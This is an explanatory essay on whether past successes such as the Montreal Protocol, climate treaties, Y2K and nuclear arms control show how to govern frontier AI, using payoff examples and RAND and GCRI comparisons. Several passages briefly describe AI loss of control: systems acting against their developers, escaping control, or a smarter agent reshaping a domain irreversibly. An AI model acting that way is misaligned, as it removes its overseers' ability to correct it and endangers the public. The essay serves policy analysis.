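# Do past successes in averting catastrophe show how to manage AI risk? Climate change, oil spills, cyberattacks and world wars as precedents

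## What is the claim that history shows AI danger can be managed, and how can it be tested?

People who debate how governments should treat artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from earlier dangers. States agreed to protect the ozone layer, tankers spill far less oil than they did in the 1970s, cyberattacks have not brought down a society, and there has been no third world war. Some writers conclude that people can manage AI as well. Others see the same events as a warning, because governments controlled several of these harms late or only in part, and may have avoided others by luck.

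In this debate, a precedent is a past case that someone offers as evidence of what will work or fail for AI. Every precedent raises the problem of transfer, which is whether a policy that worked in one field would work in another, where the conditions it depended on may differ. Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them.

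### What people fear from AI

A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a whole society or larger, up to human extinction. Writers on AI risk mostly consider three ways AI could cause one. Misuse is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause, as when an attacker has a model write code to shut down hospitals. An accident is harm that nobody intends, as when a model running a power grid makes an error that spreads before the engineers catch it. Loss of control happens when AI systems act against their developers' or operators' intentions and nobody can correct them in time. An oil spill is usually an accident and a cyberattack is a form of misuse, so people can learn about those two kinds of harm from them, but neither involves a machine that resists correction.

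Four ideas from economics and politics help explain why such harms persist. An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it, as when a factory empties waste into a river and the towns downstream pay to clean the water. Free-riding is benefiting from others' restraint without exercising the same restraint, as a fishing crew does when it ignores a catch limit that the rest of the fleet observes. A race is competition in which each side takes risks it would avoid if it were sure the others would hold back. Two AI companies are in a race if each shortens its safety tests for fear of launching second. Verification is checking that another party keeps an agreement, as a harbour inspector does by weighing every catch on the dock.

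All four come up in arguments about AI. A company that builds frontier AI would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster, and a state that restrained its companies would want to know that its rivals were doing the same.

### The reassuring argument

The reassuring argument consists of two claims about the past that its defenders often fail to distinguish. The first is that forecasts of doom have usually been wrong, and the second is that people have dealt with the dangers that were real.

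The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that some feared catastrophes were false alarms and that the world has dealt with real dangers, in an essay he adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). His example of a false alarm is the Y2K bug, the fear that programs which stored years as two digits would fail when 1999 turned into 2000. Organisations spent about 100 billion dollars worldwide on reprogramming, and at midnight almost nothing happened. Pinker puts the annihilation of humanity by AI in the same class. His examples of real dangers that the world has dealt with are atmospheric nuclear testing and the ozone hole. He adds that the world has cut its nuclear arsenals by 85 per cent, and its carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of output by 44 per cent.

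Pinker also thinks that false alarms do harm. Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the American government justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by citing a catastrophe that was only possible. Attention is limited, so a long list of exotic threats draws concern away from ordinary ones. People who expect the world to end may also stop trying to prevent it. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that they should focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones.

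James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, is blunter. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics, all of which proved wrong. A magazine announced an age of famine in 1964. Writers in the early 1970s held that the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and 8 billion now live on it. Lewis allows one exception, nuclear war, and believes that decades of films about it taught the public to expect catastrophe from every later technology. He worries that regulation based on exaggerated fear would stifle economies and hurt the less well-off most.

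The economist Jeffrey Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, starts from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI leads to human extinction within thirty years. He responds with older predictions of catastrophe, beginning with a 1946 warning from Albert Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists that nuclear weapons would surely destroy civilisation. Miron grants that this time could be different but says "we would bet against it". Swaminathan Aiyar, in The Economic Times' *Why I am an Opt’AI’mist* (2025), attributes the failure of such predictions to human ingenuity and the adaptation of markets. He cites the economist Julian Simon, who won a 1980 bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would get cheaper over the next ten years. Ehrlich had expected them to become scarcer and more expensive.

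The strongest version of the combined argument concerns the burden of proof. Forecasters have predicted many technological catastrophes, but few have happened. When a danger was real, people had time to see it, and scientists, firms and governments found solutions that the forecasters had not accounted for. Overreaction also harms people. Anyone who claims that AI will be an exception therefore needs to provide specific evidence, not just a vivid story.

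The lists of examples behind the argument are weaker than they look, though. Four of Miron's six historical examples are dismissals of a technology rather than warnings of harm, such as the computer executive Ken Olsen's 1977 remark that nobody had a reason to keep a computer at home, or Steve Ballmer's 2007 forecast that the iPhone would never win a significant share of the market. If anything, those cases suggest that experts underrate new machines. Lewis counts as a false alarm a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time, and replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. The pundit was wrong about the toll but right that a pandemic was a serious danger. Neither writer includes warnings that came true, such as those about asbestos or leaded petrol, and without them nobody can work out how often warnings fail.

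The two halves of the argument also lead to different advice. If most alarms are false, it makes sense to spend little on a new one, but if people averted real dangers by acting, it makes sense to act again. Governments protected the ozone layer by heeding a warning, so that success is a poor reason to ignore new warnings.

It can be hard to tell the two situations apart afterwards. The programmers who repaired the Y2K bug took credit for the lack of trouble that night. Pinker replies that many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and had no trouble either. Comparing those who prepared with those who did not provides the right sort of evidence, although he gives no figures.

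The historical record also doesn't settle whether AI is a false alarm. Pinker thinks it is, but his reasons have little to do with the past. He thinks people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and he finds it absurd that engineers able to build an all-powerful AI would give it control of the universe without testing it. A reader who doubts these claims about machines and engineers can accept everything he writes about Y2K and still worry about AI. Pinker describes climate change and nuclear war, by contrast, as real problems that are nowhere near solved, though he insists that this doesn't make them unsolvable.

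### The same history as a warning

Writers who fear AI use many of the same cases. *People will try to make ASI*, a post by the blogger awestover, uses nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change to make a gloomy first guess at how responsibly humanity would respond to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that surpasses human abilities. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his commanders that it was a false alarm before he knew this, partly on instinct. Sunlight on cloud tops had set off the alarm. The post also cites about twenty more such episodes, and weak efforts against climate change despite broad scientific agreement.

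It then gives reasons why AI may be harder to handle than these. AI develops very fast, experts and politicians disagree about whether it is dangerous, and companies expect to make a great deal of money from it. People understand bombs but have no experience of an adversary more intelligent than themselves. In awestover's view, even a clear sign of danger might not slow anyone down, because each government or company could take it as a reason to get ahead of its rivals, which would be a race in the sense defined above.

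The historian Michael D. Bess groups climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI as four dangers to the whole planet that still need planet-wide control. He regards the three older dangers as unresolved, which makes them hard to cite as successes. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses different historical cases to argue that when a much smarter and better organised agent enters a domain, the agent usually reshapes it to suit itself, and the earlier inhabitants cannot undo the change. This is a precedent for loss of control and does not involve treaties or safety rules.

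Miron and awestover agree that civilisation survived nuclear weapons, but they disagree about why, and therefore about what to expect next time. If deterrence and diplomacy kept the peace, people can hope to build something similar for AI. If peace depended on which officer was on duty, they have learned little that they could repeat. Survival alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because it is consistent with both and because only survivors can look back on what happened.

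People who warn about AI danger also choose which cases to cite. A list of near misses is incomplete in the same way as a list of failed prophecies unless someone also counts the times safeguards worked as designed. The complaint that humanity is hardly trying on climate leaves out the fall in emissions per dollar of output that Pinker cites.

### How officials have used past cases

To argue by analogy is to infer that a new case will probably end as an earlier one did because the two share certain features. The inference is good only if the shared features are the ones that produced the earlier outcome, and two cases can have many features in common without sharing those.

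Students of foreign policy know this problem best from Munich. In 1938 Britain and France let Adolf Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in the hope of avoiding war, and war came within a year. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Harry Truman compared the invasion to Hitler's aggression. American Foreign Relations' *The Munich Analogy* describes how it then followed almost automatically that refusing to fight would be appeasement, and that appeasement would lead to a larger war. Truman kept using the comparison to reassure the public that American troops had to stay in Korea.

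The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May studied such decisions in *Thinking in Time* (1986). According to its reviewer in The New York Review of Books, they count Truman's choice among the cases in which an administration handled history badly, even though most people now applaud the decision. They found the opposite fault in Jimmy Carter's administration, whose officials forgot relevant history during a dispute over Cuba. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, later called the affair a "very costly lapse in memory". Poor reasoning from history can evidently lead to a decision that people later approve of, which is one reason such reasoning is hard to detect when the outcome is good.

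According to The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*, Neustadt and May's central insight is that policymakers will draw comparisons from history regardless, so the task is to improve how they do it. The article applies this point to the war in Ukraine. Anyone who calls Ukraine another Munich has decided that the two situations share the factors that matter and that the differences, including Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons, are unimportant. That position can be defended, but it is much harder to defend when spelled out than as a slogan.

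A bad historical analogy can do harm if leaders use it to make a decision, rather than to justify one they have already made. Yuen Foong Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, tested whether analogies influenced the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam, using interviews with senior officials and declassified documents. He concluded that they did, and that three of them, Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, can account for the officials' choices. Truman had understood Korea through Munich, but by 1965 Korea had become a precedent in its own right. Khong also found that policymakers often use analogies poorly, which he attributed to the psychology of how people make comparisons. His evidence comes from one government and one war, but Brookings (2016) summarises similar findings by other scholars about American foreign policy more broadly. They found that policymakers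 are often selective and uncritical in their use of the past, and that the Munich analogy tends to obscure more than it clarifies.

### What to compare AI with

In AI policy, the first difficulty is choosing what to compare AI to. Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He sorted them into five groups: what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what they use it for (a weapon, a judge) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, an existential risk).

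The choice of metaphor has practical results. Lawmakers who think of AI as a product will turn to product-safety law, which does not cover risks that arise while a company is still developing a model. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* cites another of Maas's examples, in which the American military's description of the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space, helped to justify the creation of US Cyber Command. But the influence has limits. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended tougher policing, while people who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures. A majority of the virus group still favoured policing, though a smaller one than in the beast group.

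One of Maas's cases shows why a practice from another field may not transfer to AI. In computer security, publishing a flaw has traditionally helped the defenders, and some people conclude that AI researchers should publish openly too. But this practice depended on flaws being cheap to fix, and when an AI system exploits a weakness in society, a fix may be very costly or impossible.

Michael Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, tries to state such conditions explicitly. Writing for RAND, an American research organisation, he compares generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, and asks which features of each technology mattered most to attempts to govern it.

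| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (as of 1975) |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer's recommendation depends on which earlier technology AI turns out to resemble. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor, something like the international system for nuclear technology may suit it. If it poses little danger, private bodies can set the standards, as they do for the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he would look to genetic engineering, where researchers agreed on their own norms. He warns against copying the American export controls on encryption,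 which largely failed.

Genetic engineering is the most instructive comparison in Vermeer's study because similar policies had different results. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, feared that they might create dangerous microbes, and voluntarily stopped certain experiments. Laboratories observed the pause until 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. Four decades later, scientists called for a similar halt to heritable edits to human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese researcher nevertheless announced the birth of edited babies, and other researchers who knew of the work had not stopped him. Vermeer attributes the difference to the fact that the scientists of the 1970s were a small group with a narrow technical question, whereas the later dispute involved ethics, commercial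 interests and many more parties. He doubts that a moratorium on AI could succeed without agreement on the risks. A 2023 call for such a pause went unheeded, even by many of its signatories.

The scheme's main weakness is that people dispute where AI belongs in it, and AI's place may change. Today's most capable models require specialised chips. If developers could one day build dangerous models on ordinary computers, AI would become less like nuclear technology and more like encryption, and hardware controls would be less effective. Vermeer also observed in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of those for nuclear war, and thought speculative risks were unlikely to produce a strong consensus.

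Vermeer's features are mostly technical. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* (2022), a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) paper by Seth Baum and three co-authors, pays more attention to politics in comparing AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. It finds that the extreme severity of a risk may not be enough to make people act on it. People's incentives and outlook affect how they perceive a risk, especially when its size is uncertain. AI companies could play down the risks of AI, as the fossil-fuel industry has tried to do with global warming. Success often depends on whether those who stand to lose from a policy support it, and broader social and political conditions shape both the risk and the response. The asteroid case is encouraging because policymakers learned to take seriously a danger that people had once laughed at.

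This is a reason to doubt that a response will grow in proportion to the threat. It also suggests checking, for each past success, who paid for the policy and why they went along with it.

Sophia Hatz (2025) argues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, that most uses of the analogy do not require the two fields to be closely alike. Critics would drop the analogy because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of physical, military devices that states developed under their own control, while AI is general-purpose software that comes mainly from private firms. Hatz points to three uses that survive these differences. Analysts can use concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, to describe a rivalry over AI and say exactly where it differs from the nuclear one. The 1940s proposals for international control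 of atomic energy make bold proposals for AI easier to discuss. Past failures also serve as warnings. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the American atomic bomb project, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the belief that a leading team could keep its secrets until the end.

Hatz is persuasive about concepts and the range of ideas, because neither involves a prediction, but warnings do. Someone who says that secrecy failed at Los Alamos and would fail again in an AI company is claiming that a lesson from one case applies to the other, and needs the conditions to match as much as an optimist does. Hatz also repeats two cautions from the literature she reviewed: nobody can rerun history without the policy to see what would have happened, and the nuclear age is a single case.

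### Five questions for each precedent

These studies suggest a way to test the reassuring argument and the warning alike, one past case at a time.

1. Did the harm fall, and by what measure? The choice of measure can decide the answer. Pinker's 44 per cent refers to carbon dioxide per dollar of output, but the climate responds to total emissions, which can rise while that ratio falls.

2. Did the policy cause the fall? A change in prices, a new technology or plain luck may have done the work. The best evidence compares places or periods with the policy against others without it, as Pinker tries to do for Y2K.

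3. Which conditions did the policy depend on? They may be technical, like the cheap repairs that made it safe to publish software flaws, or political, like the consent of the people who bore the cost.

4. Does AI meet those conditions? The answer may differ for misuse, accidents and loss of control, and it may change within a few years if the cost of building a dangerous model falls.

5. Did the same policy fail elsewhere? A success on its own leaves every feature of the case looking important. A failure of the same policy in another setting narrows them down: scientists called for a halt in the 1970s and again over embryo editing, and the differences between the two occasions are the likeliest reasons why only the earlier halt held.

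## Why was the ozone layer protected while greenhouse emissions kept rising?

Ozone depletion and climate change come close to a controlled comparison. In both, ordinary products and industries release gases that harm people everywhere, whichever country emits them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), who compares the resulting treaties in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, notes that both kinds of gas last a very long time and that no country can solve either problem alone. Governments responded to both problems with a general convention that imposed few duties, followed by a protocol with binding limits. Yet countries have almost stopped using the gases that destroy ozone, while greenhouse gas emissions are at about their highest level ever.

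### How governments protected the ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying this ozone. Manufacturers used these cheap, non-flammable chemicals in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Molina and Rowland reasoned that CFCs drift upwards intact until strong sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up.

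The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, says the chemical industry then lobbied successfully against regulation for ten years. This slightly overstates the industry's success, since the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. But refrigeration and other uses continued, and no treaty limited them.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, promising research and cooperation but no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, which made the danger much harder to dismiss. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had already built a forum for negotiation, and its director, Mostafa Tolba, brokered compromises between governments. Ronald Reagan's administration disliked regulation but pushed for a strong treaty. The Option Space credits this to officials, such as Secretary of State George Shultz, who found the scientific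 evidence convincing.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Halving would not have been enough, but members could tighten the limits as the science and technology improved. In 1990 they agreed to phase the chemicals out.

The protocol also barred members from buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty. Later restrictions covered exports and some products that contained CFCs. A country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and customers, and could not expect to take over the business that members were giving up.

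Poorer countries needed a different incentive. Using data from about 30 countries, Swanson (2002) found that CFC production rose with income up to roughly $16,000 per person, then began to fall. Countries well below that level were giving up growth that richer countries had already enjoyed, so Swanson concluded that the protocol cost them the most. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund financed by richer members paid the added costs of switching to substitutes.

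Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and together they have phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly. The World Meteorological Organization estimated in 2022 that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066.

### Did DuPont's substitutes decide the matter?

A common explanation gives most of the credit to DuPont, an American company and the largest maker of CFCs. In The Option Space's version, DuPont had been the strongest opponent of regulation but came to support it because it had developed profitable alternatives by the mid-1980s and would benefit from a ban.

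The order of events only partly fits this explanation. DuPont said in 1986 that it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation created a demand for them. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, and few customers would have bought them voluntarily. DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after governments had signed the protocol. While governments were negotiating the treaty, DuPont had a possible substitute in prospect but no finished product ready to replace CFCs everywhere.

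Substitutes also do not explain why governments disagreed about limiting CFCs. In a response to Sunstein, Orszag and Dinan (2008) report that Britain was much more reluctant to do so than the United States, even though it also had a large chemical industry.

More plausibly, substitutes and regulation each made the other possible. Governments were willing to promise cuts because they knew replacements were feasible, and the promised cuts made it worthwhile for companies to finish developing the replacements. Hydrofluorocarbons, one group of replacements, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members of the protocol agreed to reduce them as well.

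### The climate record

The first climate treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, aimed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their combined emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, and set no limits for developing countries. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

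The economist Scott Barrett, who studies why some treaties change what states do and others don't, was an early sceptic of the Kyoto Protocol. In *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (1998), he found that the treaty's emissions cuts should be worth more to the world than they cost if countries made them cheaply, but warned that it might prove very costly and might not deliver the cuts it promised. In his report *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), he judged that Kyoto had achieved strikingly little and attributed the Montreal Protocol's success to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement.

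With the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments stopped trying to impose limits on emissions. Each country sets its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country has joined, but the agreement requires little beyond what governments have already decided to do.

In its yearly *Emissions Gap Report*, UNEP compares those pledges with what the temperature goals would require. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the October 2026 edition, puts emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. That is slightly less than in 2024, but the figures are too uncertain to show that emissions fell. Average growth has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016.

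The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, and UNEP now considers passing 1.5°C unavoidable. Even on UNEP's most favourable path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, and the world would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 to follow it. Countries' pledges, if kept in full, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent.

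A UN report projects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, and 2.1°C if they also meet their longer-term net-zero targets, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The projection for pledges was lower a year earlier, at 2.3 to 2.5°C, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). It rose because of the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and upward revisions of past emissions, one of its co-authors told NDTV in *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

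That withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, and the United States will also leave the 1992 convention on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, 2026). American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as demand for electricity grew and coal power recovered. The country had left the Paris Agreement once before, under the first Trump administration, and rejoined in 2021. Democrats promised another return at COP31, the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance* quotes one of them, Representative Yassamin Ansari, recalling that her party had told other countries the first withdrawal would not be repeated.

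COP31 ended without an overall agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on wording that many developing countries could not accept. Delegates did settle 36 narrower items, according to the Turkish presidency's count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. UN climate decisions need consensus, so a small group can block a text it finds too weak or too strong.

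Climate change is at best a partial success. The outlook has improved since 2015, when the world was on course for around 4°C of warming, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, in the Vietnamese environmental magazine Tạp chí Môi trường, puts the earlier figure at 3 to 3.5°C. The current projection of 2.8°C is lower than either. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies do reduce emissions, and solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. But greenhouse gases accumulate, so the danger keeps growing even when emissions hold steady. People who cite climate change as a precedent for managing AI can fairly claim that policy made a bad outcome less bad, but not that it brought the problem under control.

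### Why one treaty was easier than the other

In Sunstein's comparison, the United States led on ozone but resisted binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain did the reverse. Differences in how much governments care about the environment can't explain this pattern. Sunstein attributes it to what each government expected to gain and lose at home.

*Environment and Statecraft* (Barrett, 2003) reports the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates of the Montreal Protocol's costs and benefits for the United States. In 1985 dollars, the agency put the cost at about $21 billion and the benefit at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. If the United States made the cuts and no other country did, the benefit would still be about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost. Even if the agency had overstated the benefit tenfold, the benefit of acting alone would have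 been more than six times the cost.

By contrast, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated in 2000 that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. The United States joined the ozone treaty and stayed out of Kyoto, as would be expected of a government that accepted both sets of figures and considered only the national interest.

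Other scholars dispute the climate arithmetic. Guzman (2009), in *Climate Change and U.S. Interests*, argues that a fuller account of the damage reverses the result. In his view, the United States would be better off paying the whole cost of dealing with its own emissions than letting the world continue as before, even if some countries did not cooperate. The lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) goes further and denies that anyone can meaningfully apply cost-benefit analysis to climate change. He also thinks Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much more it takes to deal with it.

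Guzman may well be right about the damage, but Sunstein's explanation depends on the costs and benefits that governments perceived. If American officials believed figures like Nordhaus and Boyer's, that would help explain their conduct even if the figures were wrong. Magraw's point about breadth supports part of Sunstein's explanation. A few companies made CFCs for a limited set of uses, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, so cutting fossil fuel use was bound to cost more.

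### An example with ten countries

To see how much depends on these payoffs, suppose ten countries each decide whether to cut emissions. Each cut has a cost of 5 for the country that makes it and a benefit of 1 for each of the ten countries.

Suppose ten countries can each cut emissions, and each cut costs the country making it 5 and gives all ten countries a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and pays 5, so each gains 5. If only one cuts, it receives 1 and pays 5, so it loses 4. If nine cut, the tenth receives 9 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, a country is 4 better off if it doesn't cut. If every country reasons this way, none cuts and all get 0, although each could have gained 5. This is called free-riding, and according to the Kyoto figures, the United States faced roughly this situation.

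Now suppose that a country's own cut brings it 8 instead of 1. If it cuts alone, it gains 3. If all the others cut, it gains 12 by cutting too and 9 by not cutting. So it cuts whether or not the others do. The United States was in this position on ozone, according to the agency's figures.

Trade restrictions can lead countries to join a treaty they would otherwise stay out of. In the first case, a country gains only 1 from its own cut. If each country that cuts also stops trading with those that don't, an outsider loses 1 for every trading partner it loses. With nine countries in the treaty, these losses cancel the outsider's free benefit of 9 and leave it with 0, whereas joining would leave it with 5.

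| What a country faces | It cuts | It doesn't cut |
|---|---|---|
| Own cut worth 1, no other country cuts | −4 | 0 |
| Own cut worth 1, nine others cut | 5 | 9 |
| Own cut worth 8, no other country cuts | 3 | 0 |
| Own cut worth 8, nine others cut | 12 | 9 |
| Own cut worth 1, trade restrictions, no other country cuts | −4 | 0 |
| Own cut worth 1, trade restrictions, five others cut | 1 | 0 |
| Own cut worth 1, trade restrictions, nine others cut | 5 | 0 |

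The restrictions don't make joining worthwhile until enough countries have joined. With three others inside, a country that joins gets −1 and does better to stay out. With five others inside it gets 1, and every further member makes joining more attractive. Some countries therefore have to join before the restrictions give them a reason to, and the most likely are those whose own cuts are worth 8 to them. If five of the ten are like this, they cut in their own interest and the rest join to avoid losing trade.

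This assumes that members lose nothing when they refuse to trade. If a member also loses 1 for each broken link, seven countries must already belong before another gains by joining. A threat that hurts the countries making it is also less believable, which is why Barrett insists that sanctions be credible. Montreal's members gave up trade in a narrow group of chemicals and products. Fossil energy goes into almost everything countries trade, so a similar ban for the climate would be ruinous. The EU has tried a milder measure, a charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, and developing countries objected to it at Antalya.

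Payments can bring in countries that would otherwise lose by joining. Suppose one poor country would have to pay 12 to cut. Even with the other nine inside and trade at stake, it would lose 2 by joining, so it stays out. Its cut would be worth 9 to the others in total, so they can pay it 3 and everyone still comes out ahead. The Multilateral Fund worked on this principle.

In *A Portfolio System of Climate Treaties*, Barrett proposes several climate agreements instead of one covering all emissions. Negotiators could then look for parts of the problem that resemble ozone depletion, where substitutes exist or trade rules would work. The 2016 agreement on hydrofluorocarbons dealt with one such part.

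### Which of these does AI resemble?

For AI, restraint might mean delaying a powerful model until its developer has tested it properly. AI is then more like ozone if a company or state that delays alone benefits on balance, and more like climate change if it does not.

The argument that AI developers face incentives like those of greenhouse gas emitters starts with competition. A company that delays a model bears the full loss of customers and investment, while everyone on earth shares the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model a few months later, the delay may hardly reduce that risk. States also fear falling behind militarily. awestover expects this kind of race, in which even a clear sign of danger could make each side hurry.

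The opposing case is that a dangerous system often harms its maker first. A developer whose model wrecks customers' files will lose those customers, and a government that loses control of a military system is likely to do so inside its own networks. Few companies build frontier models, just as few made CFCs, so one company's caution may remove a sizeable part of the total risk. On this view, a developer would test its models carefully for its own sake, even if no rival did.

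Both sides can agree on how to do the calculation and still disagree about the numbers. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost a company 100 and that holding back costs it 5. If the company thinks its own project raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, holding back saves it an expected 1, which is less than 5, so it carries on. If it thinks the figure is eight points, the expected saving is 8 and it stops, even if no other company does. Someone who shares Pinker's view of AI would put the figure near zero. Which past treaty looks relevant therefore depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is, and better evidence of danger could change a company's choice without any treaty.

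That calculation also assumes that the danger goes away if the company holds back. If a rival takes its place, even a company that believes in the eight points gains little by stopping. So the ozone comparison fits best for accidents that would mainly hurt the developer, and worst for loss of control in a close race. Misuse is also closer to climate change, because the victims of a cyberattack mostly have no connection to the company whose model the attacker used.

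Trade rules could help an AI agreement if its members controlled something that outsiders needed. Advanced AI chips are an obvious candidate, since few firms can make them. But the Montreal Protocol's trade rules needed a large enough group of members at the start, and the United States and China account for most frontier AI development. If either stayed out, it would be too important to isolate as Montreal's members could isolate a small country that wanted CFCs. The American record on the Paris Agreement is a further problem, because countries can rely less on a partner's restraint if its next government may abandon it.

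AI also has no obvious counterpart to DuPont's substitutes. A refrigerator keeps food just as cold with a different chemical, so most customers lost nothing they cared about. Customers pay for frontier AI largely because it can carry out long and varied tasks without help, and that ability is also much of what makes a system dangerous if it escapes control or an attacker uses it.

The optimistic reply is that many customers don't need all of that ability. A hospital that wants help reading scans, for example, can use a system that does only that. Better safety techniques might also let a company sell a general model that is equally useful but much less dangerous. A company that led in these techniques would have the same reason DuPont had to welcome regulation, because a strict rule would help it win customers from its rivals. The ozone case suggests that governments can act before the techniques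 are finished, provided that companies see a feasible way to develop them. If safer models remain noticeably less capable, though, choosing them would put a developer at a disadvantage, and it is unclear who would accept that alone.

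## Can expert panels and disclosure rules from climate policy work for AI?

A government's or company's decision to hold back on AI depends partly on how dangerous it believes AI to be, and most governments cannot examine the most capable models themselves. Climate policy faced a similar problem. Governments set up an expert panel to tell them what scientists knew about climate change, and journalists later found that oil companies had also known a great deal about it. Some people now cite the panel as a model for AI, and the companies' conduct as a reason to make AI developers publish what they know.

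### How the climate panel works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. The panel assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate the unpaid scientists who write its assessments, and a bureau of elected scientists selects them.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change sends a first draft of each report to other experts for review, then a second draft to both experts and governments. Its authors must answer every comment. For the 2021 volume on the physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 publications and answered about 78,000 comments.

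They also write a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates must approve line by line, by consensus, at a meeting that lasts a week or more. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters, which governments accept without editing. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates resisted a sentence about human influence on the climate, and the meeting settled on calling that influence "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed charts of emissions by country income group from the summary, though the charts stayed in the full report. The procedure can weaken a summary, but a government that has approved every line will find it awkward to dispute the findings later.

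The IPCC is also slow. Its sixth cycle of reports ran from 2015 to 2023. But it publishes special reports between the main ones, including a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming that governments requested when they adopted the Paris Agreement.

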